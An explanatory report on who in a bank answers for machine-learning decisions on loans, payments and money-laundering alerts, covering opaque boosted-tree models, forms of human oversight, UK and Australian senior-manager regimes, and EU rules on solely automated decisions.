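# Human accountability for machine-learning decisions in banking and the limits of human oversight of opaque models

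## Which decisions do banks leave to machine learning, and what makes the models opaque?

Banks use machine learning to help decide who gets a loan, which payments go through and which transactions to investigate. A machine-learning model is a formula that a computer has fitted to past cases, rather than a set of rules written by hand. It can process more cases in an hour than a bank's staff could read in a year, but some of the most accurate models use calculations that no reviewer can follow. The bank must still answer for each result to the customer, its supervisors and sometimes a court. Human accountability for machine decisions concerns who in the bank has that duty and what they must do to meet it. Some people think a person should approve every decision before it takes effect. Others think it is better for people to check a well-chosen share of the decisions and closely monitor the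 model and those who build it.

### From application to repayment

A hypothetical customer applies through her bank's app to borrow £8,000 over four years. She enters her income, employer and rent. The bank's software adds her record from a credit reference agency (past loans, missed payments, how much of her credit limits she uses) and her current account history. It converts this into a few dozen or a few hundred numbers, such as the share of her income that goes on debt. The model uses these numbers to calculate a score, which estimates the probability that a borrower like her will fall seriously behind, for instance by missing three monthly payments within the first year.

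People in the bank choose the cut-off, the score at which a model's output turns into a yes, a no or a referral to a member of staff. As a simple example, suppose the bank earns £600 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses £5,400 on one that fails. If the probability of failure is p, the expected profit is 600(1 − p) − 5,400p, which is zero at p = 10%. A bank that cared only about profit would lend below 10% and decline above it. In practice it might refer everyone between 8% and 12% to an underwriter (a member of staff who assesses loans), and it would add fixed rules, such as a minimum age, that apply whatever the score. The applicant's estimate is 6%, so the bank approves her loan within seconds, but it would have declined her using the same model if managers had set the cut-off at 5%.

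Over the following months the bank learns whether she pays, and its developers use such outcomes to build the next version of the model. Some banks also run models on loans already made. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the body that coordinates national financial authorities, describes a large regional bank that uses models to monitor small-business borrowers for signs of failing cash flow. In 2022 that bank identified over 95% of its bad small-business loans at least three months before the borrowers had trouble repaying. The case study does not report how many sound borrowers the models also flagged, so the 95% could reflect a model that separates bad loans from sound ones well or one that flags many borrowers of both kinds.

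Repayment data is also incomplete because it shows which loans defaulted but not whether declined applicants would have repaid. A default does not prove that the decision to lend was a mistake, either. Of a hundred borrowers with a 6% risk of default, about six will default, and the bank allowed for those losses when it priced the loans.

### Payments and suspicious transactions

Banks handle far more card payments than loan applications, and have only a fraction of a second to allow or block each one. One large international bank in the Financial Stability Board's report monitors more than 80 million signals a day across payments and digital banking. It has also built an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal with little human involvement, to look for new fraud patterns and draft rules to catch them. Fraud analysts approve every new rule before it goes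 live, but nobody approves the individual payments. The bank reports that the agent helped cut fraud losses by over 20% between the first half of its 2025 financial year and the same period of 2026, but this comparison cannot separate the agent's effect from other changes over that year.

Wrongly blocking a payment embarrasses the customer at the till and leads to a phone call, but the bank can usually correct the error the same day. When the model misses a fraud, the error is harder to correct because the money may be gone within minutes.

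In money-laundering checks, the model typically flags transactions for an investigator, who reviews the file over hours or days and decides whether the bank should report the customer to the authorities, the most serious consequence of an alert. Nobody reviews the transactions that the model doesn't flag. A false alert wastes an investigator's time and may leave an innocent customer with a restricted account and no explanation. If the model misses a case, criminal money gets through, and the bank may not find out for years.

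### Secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons people call a model a "black box". The first is secrecy, when a company hides its method to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming it. The second is that most people lack the specialist skills to read code and statistics. The third is complexity that remains even when an expert has the code, the data and unlimited time.

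A bank can negotiate access to a vendor's documents and hire or train people who understand them, but neither step addresses the third source of opacity. The term *opaque model* is therefore best reserved for a model that a competent reviewer cannot follow from inputs to output, even with full access.

Comparing two credit models shows where that line falls. The older is the points-based scorecard. Suppose every applicant starts with 500 points and needs 520 to pass. An applicant gains 40 for two years without a missed payment and 25 for five years in the same job, and loses 30 for using more than four-fifths of her credit limits. The applicant from the earlier example meets all three conditions, so she scores 535 and passes. A reviewer can see at once that without the points for her job she would have scored 510 and failed. The points usually come from a statistical fit to past loans, so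 a scorecard is also learned from data, but the finished model is short enough to print on one page.

The newer kind is the boosted-tree model, which developers build by a method called gradient boosting. Its basic part is a small decision tree: a chain of yes-or-no questions that sorts applicants into groups and attaches a number to each group. The computer fits a first tree to past loans, then a second tree to the errors that the first one left, then a third to what still remains, and so on for several hundred rounds. To score an applicant with features x, the model adds up the numbers from all the trees:

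F(x) = F₀ + η · (h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h_M(x)), and p = 1 / (1 + e^(−F(x)))

Here F₀ is a starting value, h_m(x) is the number from tree m, η is a small step size that limits each tree's influence, and the second formula turns the sum into a probability. A model with 500 trees, each six questions deep, can contain 32,000 such numbers. An applicant's score is calculated from 500 of them, one from each tree, selected by up to 3,000 yes-or-no answers.

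A patient reviewer could check every sum in the boosted-tree model but could not give a single value for five years in the same job. The scorecard gives every applicant 25 points for them. In the boosted-tree model, their effect depends on income, debts, age of the account and any other variables in the same trees, so another year in the job may help one applicant, make no difference to a second and count against a third. Accounting for these combinations also makes the model more accurate than the scorecard, which misses them because it gives everyone the same points.

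Gradient boosting accounted for 32% of all use cases reported in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator. Transformers, the type of model behind chatbots, came second with 10%. These shares cover every use in every kind of financial firm, so they do not show how many loan decisions are made with gradient boosting. However, the Financial Stability Board reports that several banks use gradient boosting or neural networks to approve or decline credit applications, particularly for cards and car loans.

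Banks face all three sources of opacity at once. The AI Consortium's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), from a forum of firms and UK authorities, record members' concern that firms have limited visibility over the design of vendors' models and over when those models change, often at short notice. Better contracts could reduce some of this secrecy. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that participants from regulated firms described bottlenecks in AI skills. They also argued that the traditional emphasis on understanding how a model's inputs map to its outputs was no longer tenable, or not fully effective, for increasingly complex models. Firms have an interest in lighter checks, but the arithmetic of the 500 trees supports their point about complexity. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 81% of firms using AI tried to make their models easier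 to understand with at least one explanation method, which estimates how much each input contributed to a result.

### Accountability and the forms of oversight

Accountability, responsibility and liability have different meanings in this field. *Accountability* is the duty to answer for a decision, which includes giving reasons for it and, if it was wrong, correcting it and bearing the sanction. *Responsibility* is the job of doing something or of seeing that others do it. A data scientist is responsible for fitting the loan model and an operations team for handling referred cases, and both can delegate parts of the work. *Liability* is narrower, and means a legal obligation to pay compensation or a penalty. A bank that declines a good customer because of a careless but lawful choice of cut-off may owe her no money, but it is still accountable for the decision and should be able to explain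 and review it.

Firms tend not to separate doing the work from being accountable for it. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 72% said they assign accountability for AI uses to executive leadership, 64% named developers and data scientists, and 57% named the business staff who use the system. Most reported three or more accountable persons or bodies. Sharing accountability is riskier than sharing the work, because each party can blame the others.

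*Human oversight* is any arrangement that lets people watch, correct, override or stop an automated system. A person *overrides* a model by reversing its decision. The main forms of oversight differ in when people step in and how many decisions they see.

| Form of oversight | What people do | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each decision ("human-in-the-loop") | Confirm every output before it takes effect | An underwriter signs off every yes and every no |
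| Referral | Decide the cases that the system hands over | An underwriter decides applications between 8% and 12% |
| Oversight by exception ("human-on-the-loop") | Let the system decide alone, and step in periodically or after an alert | A team investigates when the approval rate jumps overnight |
| Review after the decision | Re-assess decisions already in force and override the wrong ones | Staff re-open a declined application after a complaint |
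| Stop switch | Turn the system off or restore an earlier version | The bank returns to last year's scorecard |

Banks usually combine these measures. Even the simplest, a switch that turns the model off, takes preparation. Applications keep arriving, so the switch is of little use unless an older model or enough staff can take over.

A person's presence alone does not make any of these forms of oversight effective. The Financial Stability Board lists the assumption that human involvement ensures effective oversight as one of the misconceptions that weaken it. The FCA published examples of good practice in October 2026. According to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, they include keeping human oversight meaningful instead of treating it as a box-ticking exercise.

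### How far banks have gone

In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, UK financial firms reported some degree of automated decision-making in 55% of their AI use cases. Of those, 24% were semi-autonomous: the system makes a range of decisions alone but refers critical or ambiguous ones to people, as in the referral band of the loan example. Only 2% of use cases involved fully autonomous decisions.

The survey counted use cases, so the 2% doesn't show what share of decisions people still take. A chatbot that twenty employees consult counts as one use case, and so does a fraud model that screens millions of payments. The firms rated only 16% of their use cases as high in materiality, meaning how much depends on a model, judged by its purpose and the size of the business it affects. Retail banking was one of the areas where such cases were most common.

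In self-assessments, 46% of firms said they only partially understood the AI technologies they use, while 34% claimed complete understanding. The Bank of England attributed the partial understanding largely to third-party models, which made up a third of use cases. For a boosted-tree model, "complete understanding" probably means that the firm built the model and knows its data, method and test results, not that anyone can follow its path from input to output.

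The Bank of England's newer survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), was published on 26 October and drew 196 respondents, 86% of whom use AI, up from 75% in 2024. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the two surveys, and that most of the detailed findings rest on 105 full responses. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, but only 24% did so for systems from third parties. Yet these less well understood third-party systems had grown to 39% of all reported systems and 53% of the highly material ones.

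In the 2026 survey, 80% of respondents had deployed AI agents of some kind, but 2% had deployed agents with broad autonomy (a separate figure from the earlier 2%). Fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments. These results are evidence of caution about agents, but they don't apply to older scoring models, because a boosted-tree model that declines a card application is not an agent.

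Bankers expect to go well beyond this. Gibson (2026), in *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI*, reported on a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries by FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft. In the survey, 76% expected autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031, 63% would accept a black-box model if it performed better than one they could explain, and 42% had no defined switch for turning off a model that crosses preset limits. The sponsors, SAS and Microsoft, sell AI systems to banks, and SAS also sells software for managing the risks of such systems, so both gain if banks feel they must adopt AI quickly and govern it better. The forecasts are best read as a sign of bankers' mood. The finding on stop switches is more useful because respondents were describing their own banks at the time, though SAS has reason to publicise a lack of the controls it sells.

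### A lender with 100,000 decisions a month

None of these surveys measures how many automated decisions are wrong or where the errors occur, and the case for or against human review depends on both. A hypothetical lender, for example, might make 100,000 automated loan decisions a month that fall into three groups.

| Group | Decisions a month | Share wrong | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: routine cases | 90,000 | 1% | 900 |
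| B: cases near the cut-off | 8,000 | 8% | 640 |
| C: unusual or large cases | 2,000 | 20% | 400 |
| All | 100,000 | 1.94% | 1,940 |

A decision is "wrong" if an experienced underwriter would reverse it after carefully re-assessing the whole file, with verified documents and enough time. This definition does not depend on how the loan turns out, so it covers declined applicants, who have no loan outcome, and does not count an ordinary default as a mistake. It is a simplification because it treats the underwriter's re-assessment as correct and gives a wrongful refusal the same weight as a loan the borrower cannot afford.

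Groups B and C make up a tenth of the volume but contain 1,040 of the 1,940 wrong decisions, a little over half. A reviewer will find an error in one of every five files in group C, but in only about one of every hundred in group A. Because group A is so large, it still contains 900 errors, more than either of the other groups.

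## Why can a bank not hand responsibility to a model?

The hypothetical lender is accountable for all 1,940 of its wrong decisions each month, including those no employee saw. It can delegate decisions to a model, much as it does to staff, but it remains accountable for them. This is because of the bank's legal position, what a model cannot do, and the choices people make when they use one.

### Duties, sanctions and choices

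The bank holds the licence to lend and is a party to every loan contract. It also owes the customer legal duties, such as checking that she can afford the loan and not discriminating against her. A model is not a legal person, so it cannot hold a licence, sign a contract or owe anyone a duty. If the bank could transfer its duties to a model, a customer with a complaint would have no one to sue.

Legislators could change that. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", liable for the damage they cause. The idea has a precedent in companies, which are also legal persons. But a fine works on a company because it costs shareholders money and managers their bonuses, and these people can change what the company does. A loan model has no money to lose and would calculate the same scores after a fine as before.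 A law could require a compensation fund for each model, from which customers could claim, but the bank or its insurer would have to fill it, so the cost would fall on those who decided to use the model.

A model cannot give a full account of a decision either. Software can calculate that high card balances lowered an applicant's score, but it cannot justify a cut-off of 10%, because managers chose that figure for reasons the model does not contain. Even if a chatbot generated a fluent justification, the applicant could not hold the chatbot to it and would still need the bank to reopen her application.

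People make much of a "machine decision" in advance, partly by setting the cut-off. With the profit and loss figures from the £8,000 loan example, a loan with a 12% probability of failure loses the bank £120 on average. A manager who raises the cut-off from 10% to 12% to win market share will lend to more people who cannot repay, without changing the model. Managers also decide which products the model covers, which past loans the developers fit it to and how many staff handle referrals, and the bank keeps the profit from faster and cheaper decisions. Most of the moral responsibility comes from these choices, and people at the bank would still have made them even if the law recognised electronic persons.

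Responsibility for a model's decisions does not by itself require a bank to have a person approve each one. Long before machine learning, banks were responsible for the lending of thousands of branch employees, even though directors did not approve every loan.

At a conference in Mumbai on 11 August 2026, the governor of the Reserve Bank of India, which supervises the country's banks, told bankers that responsibility for a bank's decisions rests with the bank. In the speech, *Winning in the AI Era*, Malhotra (2026) also said that no customer, auditor or supervisor should have to accept "The model decided" as an answer. According to Outlook Business, he added as he spoke that the vendor is not responsible either. His deputy, Swaminathan J., had said in April that lenders cannot outsource responsibility to an algorithm, vendor or platform, as Informist Media reported in *AI in Finance*. These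 speeches are not binding rules, and the Reserve Bank's guidelines on model risk were still a draft in August. In his August speech, Malhotra also urged banks to adopt AI faster and argued that only machine learning could keep pace with modern fraud.

### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (2004), by the philosopher Andreas Matthias, makes the best-known argument against the view that people are always responsible for what a machine does. People normally hold someone responsible for a machine's behaviour only if that person could have predicted and prevented it. Matthias argued that the makers and operators of a learning machine can lose both abilities, because its behaviour depends on what it has learned rather than on instructions they wrote. Blaming them would then be unfair, and there is nobody else to blame. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which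 he thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which no one can fairly be blamed.

The argument has some force in banking. A boosted-tree model might decline a reliable applicant because of an unusual combination of her income, her debts and the age of her account. No developer wrote a rule against that combination, and the manager who approved the model did not know it contained one.

However, Matthias was most concerned with machines that keep learning while in use. A bank can freeze its loan model between versions and test it on thousands of past applications before it scores any new customers. Staff cannot predict every result, but they can estimate how often the model will be wrong, and for which groups, by re-assessing a sample of files. The hypothetical lender can expect about 1,940 wrong decisions in 100,000 without knowing which applicants they will affect. It can then decide whether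 that number is tolerable, set money aside for compensation and make it easy for applicants to complain. If it never measured the error rate, it chose to use an untested model on people's loan applications, which is harder to defend.

A bank that deploys a model it cannot predict has therefore made a decision, and it can answer for that decision. The same is true of a model that keeps learning, because the bank knows the model will change and can choose whether to allow it. A bank has less freedom with card payments, because staff could not check them in time. It still chooses between simple rules and a less predictable model, and decides how many legitimate payments it is willing to block to catch more fraud.

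In July 2025 the student-loan company Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million and to set up testing and oversight of its models, settling allegations by Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell. She alleged that Earnest had failed to test its underwriting models for unequal effects on different groups of applicants, and had trained a model on earlier discretionary decisions by people. One input was the average default rate at an applicant's college, which she said put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Until 2023 a fixed rule also rejected applicants who did not have at least a green card, the US permit for permanent residence. There was no trial, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. If they were, Earnest could have foreseen the problem without predicting any individual score, because it had chosen the input and the rule and could have run the tests.

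The reply to Matthias works well for the bank as an institution but less well for the individuals in it. A company can owe a customer a correction and compensation even when no employee did anything wrong, but blaming a person who was not at fault is unfair. Suppose a developer tests a loan model carefully, independent colleagues validate it (check critically that it is sound) and a manager studies their findings before approving it. The model then declines a good applicant because of a combination of inputs that nobody thought to test. The bank should correct the decision, and that is enough because none of these people deserves punishment.

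Cases where several people each do slightly too little are more troubling. A developer leaves self-employed applicants out of a test, a manager doubles the maximum loan a few months later, and the complaints team stops sending reports. Together these lapses harm hundreds of self-employed customers, though no single lapse would have, and each person can point to the others. Opacity makes this worse, because if "I could not have understood it" counts as an excuse, executives are safer from blame when they use models they don't understand.

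Regulators have responded by requiring banks to name, in advance, the people who will have to show what they did. Buckley, Zetzsche and colleagues (2021) argue in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Finance* that such personal-responsibility regimes are the most effective answer to opaque AI in finance because the people responsible cannot use a model's opacity as a defence. They would also have firms check AI systems before adopting them, require the systems to be explainable, and set up committees to review AI. Although the article is subtitled *Putting the Human in the Loop*, its central proposal is to make people personally answerable for AI, without requiring anyone to approve each output.

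### Senior managers and reasonable steps

The UK introduced its Senior Managers and Certification Regime for banks in 2016. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) attributes the detailed requirements in statute to low confidence in financial regulation after the financial crisis. A bank must allocate clear responsibilities to its key decision-makers. Regulators specify some of these in their rules as "prescribed responsibilities", and the Bank of England gives compliance with the outsourcing rules as one example. Each senior manager also has a written statement of responsibilities, which an investigator can use to identify who was responsible for an area.

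A regulator can punish a senior manager under the regime's statutory "duty of responsibility" only if it proves that the bank broke a requirement, that she was responsible at the time for managing the activity concerned, and that she did not take the steps a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach. A separate conduct rule requires her to take reasonable steps to ensure that her part of the business complies with the regulators' requirements.

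Reasonable steps for the hypothetical lender's head of consumer lending would probably include seeing the model's test results for the kinds of customer she lends to, asking who validated it and what they objected to, limiting the size of loan it can approve alone, and acting on reports of rising errors. She would not need to trace a score through 500 decision trees. The chief information officer might separately have to answer for the supplier that runs the software, because more than one person can be held responsible for the same failure under the regime.

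The best-documented application of the test concerns outsourced IT. In 2015 TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, decided to move its systems to a new platform that SABIS, the IT business of its Spanish parent Sabadell, would build and run. When TSB switched over in April 2018, online, mobile and telephone banking failed for many customers. The disruption affected all 550 branches, and some problems lasted for months.

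The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, in its *Final Notice* (2023). His written responsibilities included the migration and the relationship with SABIS. About two weeks before the switch, SABIS sent a letter expressing confidence in the platform, although some tests were unfinished. The letter relied partly on confirmations that SABIS had received, or still expected, from its own suppliers. The regulator found that these assurances were to some extent statements of good intention or expectation rather than reports of completed work.

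Abarca said in one paragraph of a memo that TSB could rely on the letter. He did not attach it, and it was not in the board's papers. He had not checked whether SABIS had critically assessed its suppliers' confirmations, nor had he made sure that TSB formally re-assessed SABIS after earlier, smaller launches on the platform ran into trouble. The regulator fined him £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he settled. It had already fined the bank £18.9 million after a similar discount, so he was held accountable in addition to TSB.

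The technical causes were largely problems with configuration, capacity and coding. The regulator fined Abarca for relying too heavily on the supplier's word, and did not claim that he should have predicted any particular fault. The same reasoning applies to opaque models, because an executive can fail to make proper enquiries about a model even if nobody could have foreseen its exact mistake. The regulator also judged that his conduct fell outside the range of reasonable responses, a standard that allows decisions that other competent managers would not have made.

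The case is still only an analogy. A migration happens on a known date and its failure is obvious, whereas a loan model that wrongly declines one applicant in fifty could run for years before anyone noticed. Without a visible failure, a regulator might never ask what steps the manager had taken.

Australia's Financial Accountability Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2024, rests on similar principles. Banks must register "accountable persons", who must take reasonable steps to prevent serious breaches of certain laws. The Australian statute describes those steps in more detail, and they include good governance and risk controls, procedures for finding and fixing problems, and safeguards against inappropriate delegation. A manager who left lending decisions to a model without limits or monitoring would struggle to meet the requirement on delegation.

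The UK and Australian regimes differ more in their sanctions than in their duties. UK regulators can fine a senior manager directly for failing to take reasonable steps, which attaches a public penalty to a particular failure. In Australia, an executive who breaches the same kind of duty can lose deferred bonuses and be disqualified. The statute sets no direct fine for that breach, though it does provide penalties for people involved in the bank's own breach. The Australian approach may affect daily behaviour more because so much of an executive's pay is at stake, but neither regime has yet produced a well-known case about a machine-learning model that would allow a comparison.

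### When a named person cannot explain the decision

Naming a manager as responsible for a model does not ensure that she understands its decisions. Shabad (2026), in *The three-year test*, argues that people can answer for a decision only if they authored it, meaning they understood the context and could have chosen differently. Once a system decides alone, the managers who are still nominally responsible can describe what it did but cannot answer for it. He proposes that a senior leader should be able to defend an important decision three years later, under hostile questioning and without documents.

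Shabad's example is Danske Bank, where the Danish regulator found decision-making so poorly documented that directors could not answer some of its questions. The scandal was about money laundering and did not involve AI, so it shows that accountability can exist in name only even without automation. The demand for authorship is also too strict for individual loans, because the head of a large lending business has never been the author of each one. But she can be the author of the decision to use a model, and Shabad's test works well for that decision. She should be able to remember why the bank accepted a certain error rate and which alternative it rejected.

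Large firms also split up the knowledge she would need. According to a law-firm article on Mondaq, access to an AI system's data and outputs is typically spread across technology, operations, compliance and risk teams. A statement of responsibilities can identify who is accountable, but it does not give her that information.

The law firm HCR Law asked whether a senior manager could make decisions about a tool knowing only its general premise, without understanding its more complex features in depth. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the FCA publish guidance by the end of the year on the level of assurance expected from senior managers when AI causes harm, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*.

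The FCA offered examples instead of detailed guidance. In its reply to the committee, it pointed to a 2024 update on how its existing rules, including the senior managers regime, apply to AI (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026). By June it had repeated that it would not introduce new regulations for AI (FOW, 2026). On 19 October it published 20 short case studies and a set of good practices, which Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) describes as illustrative and non-exhaustive.

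The most relevant good practice is for senior managers to take reasonable steps to understand and mitigate AI risks in their own areas, and to seek information and expertise where they need it. The National Law Review also reports that the FCA found some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding how to govern them, leaving gaps in accountability that they could not fully close later. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) adds that the regulator expects senior managers to be personally accountable for AI systems and believes many firms still invest too little in governance.

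This partly answers HCR Law's question. If a manager may rely on expertise, she does not have to follow the model's calculations herself. But the FCA's wording leaves open how many tests are enough and when she should overrule an expert who says a model is safe. In November, the lawyer David Rundle complained in *AI exposes senior management accountability gap* (2026) that the findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects. His criticism is fair about legal certainty, but with a fixed list of steps, managers could complete the same list for a harmless chatbot and a high-volume lending model, then claim to have done enough in both cases.

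Another option is to make one senior manager responsible for all AI. The FCA has consulted on a prescribed responsibility of this kind, according to Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI*. This would give investigators a single name, but the head of lending could then treat her own model as someone else's responsibility, even though she controls its cut-off and sees the complaints about it. Under the October good practice, each manager deals with AI risk in her own area, which keeps responsibility closer to the people who make such decisions.

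### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on someone far more junior. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how people blame the nearest human operator for the failure of an automated system over which that person had little control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

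One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. After ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots, suddenly in control, stalled the aircraft. They made errors, but automation had left pilots with less practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them at the most difficult moment. An explanation that stops at pilot error leaves out the people who designed that arrangement.

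A bank can create the same arrangement in an office. Suppose the hypothetical lender sends its 8,000 monthly cases near the cut-off to two junior reviewers. Over 20 working days, each must review 200 files a day, or about one every two minutes in a seven-hour day. They see the score but not the reasons for it, and their manager questions them whenever they override the model. About 640 of the decisions are wrong. If the reviewers confirm them all, each will have signed off on about 320 wrong decisions in a month. When a customer complains, the file will show that a person checked the decision, and the bank can describe the problem as human error.

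The reviewers had too little time, information and authority to prevent most of these errors, so it would be unfair to hold them accountable. Those who set the workload and discouraged overrides had far more control. A reviewer is still at fault if she had what she needed and ignored it, for instance by approving files unopened when she had half an hour for each. The UK regime does not automatically protect reviewers, because basic conduct rules apply to most bank staff as well as to executives. A record of who decided the staffing and what the reviewers could see helps protect them.

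Adding a reviewer can therefore make accountability worse. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) draw on healthcare research about the risk that clinicians, and even patients, become scapegoats for opaque systems. They conclude that merely inserting people into the decision cycle may create new responsibility gaps. A senior manager whose statement of responsibilities includes a model, but who has no budget to test it and no power to switch it off, faces much the same danger as the reviewer with two minutes per file.

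### Models from outside vendors

A bank remains accountable for a model it buys. This situation is common, since third-party systems made up more than half of the highly material systems in the Bank of England's 2026 survey. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note that the FCA's October examples cover tools supplied by a third party or embedded in another system. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the regulator's message is that firms cannot outsource responsibility to algorithms or technology vendors.

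If a vendor's faulty model leads a bank to decline good customers, the bank may be able to claim its losses back from the vendor under their contract. Whether or not that claim succeeds, the bank must put things right with the customers, who never chose the vendor and usually don't know it exists.

TSB's experience suggests that a bank should check a vendor's assurances for itself. If a vendor writes that its credit model is "validated and free of bias", a manager should ask whose applicants the vendor tested it on, which version it tested and which tests it has not finished. A model that performed well on American card customers may perform badly on British applicants for car loans. The manager should then have the bank's own staff run the model on the bank's past applications, and do so again when the vendor changes the model. Abarca's failings included not having SABIS formally re-assessed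 as problems emerged. Showing that the contract met the regulator's rules would not be enough, since the Prudential Regulation Authority rejected that reasoning in his case.

These checks depend on access, which the bank has to negotiate before it signs with a vendor. Malhotra told Indian banks to secure a right to audit, a right to explanation and a credible plan for leaving the vendor in their outsourcing agreements. An audit lets the bank examine the vendor's evidence, and the right to explanation helps it tell a declined borrower why. Both rights are weak without an exit plan, because a bank that cannot replace the model has little leverage when an audit goes badly. Because a bank cannot answer for a model it doesn't know it is using, he also asked banks to keep a complete inventory of their AI systems, including those inside vendors' products.

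Small banks may lack the bargaining power to get such terms from a large technology company. TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, a response from an industry body, asks for more clarity on how the senior managers regime applies when supply chains include technology providers that financial regulators do not supervise. The request is reasonable, because a manager cannot take a step that a vendor makes impossible. But she can usually decline to use the model, or restrict it to small loans and low volumes until the vendor provides the evidence. If she uses the model at full scale without that evidence, she will have to defend that choice.

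The UK government can relieve some of this pressure by designating major AI and cloud companies as "critical third parties", which would bring the services they supply to finance under direct regulatory oversight. Regulation Tomorrow reported in April that the Treasury expected to make its first designation decisions in 2026. Designation could give regulators information that a small bank could not obtain alone. It would not transfer the bank's duties to the provider, so the bank would still have to decide whether the model suits its own customers.

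## Do the law and supervisors require a person to approve each decision?

The law and supervisors generally do not require a person to approve each decision. EU and UK law restrict important decisions that a machine takes entirely alone, but a lender can usually comply by letting the customer get a person involved afterwards. The rules are stricter about who oversees a model and what that person must be able to do. For anti-money-laundering checks on customers, however, the EU will soon require human involvement in certain individual decisions.

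### The EU's ban on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The wording also covers approvals, since a loan contract has legal effects.

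The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reads the "right" in Article 22 as a general prohibition, which a bank can break even if no customer invokes the right. A bank may leave the decision to a machine only if this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the customer, EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the customer explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the bank must at least let the customer obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

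Lenders often want to use the contract exception, but whether they can depends largely on what "necessary" means. In guidelines revised in 2018, the Article 29 Working Party, a body of EU data protection authorities since replaced by the European Data Protection Board, accepted that routine human involvement can be impractical when there is too much data to process. But it said that automation is not necessary if an effective and less intrusive method exists. The hypothetical lender with 100,000 decisions a month has a fairly good argument that automation is necessary, because at ten minutes a file it would need about 120 full-time reviewers. A private bank with forty mortgage applications a month would struggle to make the same case. The guidelines don't specify how many decisions a lender must handle before automation counts as necessary.

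In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to settle the point with an amendment under which an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it. Customers would keep their right to human intervention. The proposal is separate from the changes to the EU's AI Act that became law in July 2026, which did not amend Article 22. The article's existing wording applies unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt the proposal.

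Whether the GDPR's restriction on automated decisions applies to a payment decision depends first on how seriously it affects the customer. Blocking one card payment for an hour probably does not affect her "significantly", but freezing her account for three weeks could stop her paying the rent. The GDPR's preamble names fraud monitoring as a purpose for which a member state may authorise automated decisions, so banks may have a different exception for fraud monitoring.

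### When a score is already the decision

Many lenders buy scores from a credit agency, which makes it less obvious who makes the decision. A German lender turned down a woman, identified in court papers as OQ, after it received a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's dominant credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what had gone into the score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its business customers made the decisions.

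In December 2023 the Court of Justice rejected that argument (case C-634/21). It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused applicants with low scores. The judges also worried that counting only the lender's final step would leave a gap in protection. OQ could then ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender did not know how the score worked, and these rules would not let her demand one from the agency, which did. The judges left the German court to decide whether national law authorised the scoring.

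The ruling concerned an outside agency, so it doesn't settle what happens when a bank scores applicants with its own model and an employee signs the result. But its reasoning extends naturally to that case. If the employee follows the score almost every time, it would be strange to treat the decision as human merely because the score came from inside the bank.

### What makes human involvement more than a formality?

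A bank that wants to stay outside Article 22 needs a person with real influence on the outcome. The Working Party takes the view that a company cannot escape the rules by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard in April 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber's software had flagged the drivers, and the company said that its staff had then reviewed the cases. The court found that the staff's involvement was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had. A bank that relied on a team of reviewers would also need evidence that their involvement was more than symbolic.

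The two junior reviewers from the earlier example, who were given two minutes per file and no reasons for the score, would probably fail this test. Their lender would then be worse off than one that had openly automated the cases. It would have made thousands of solely automated decisions a month without identifying an exception or arranging the safeguards, because it believed a signature made both unnecessary.

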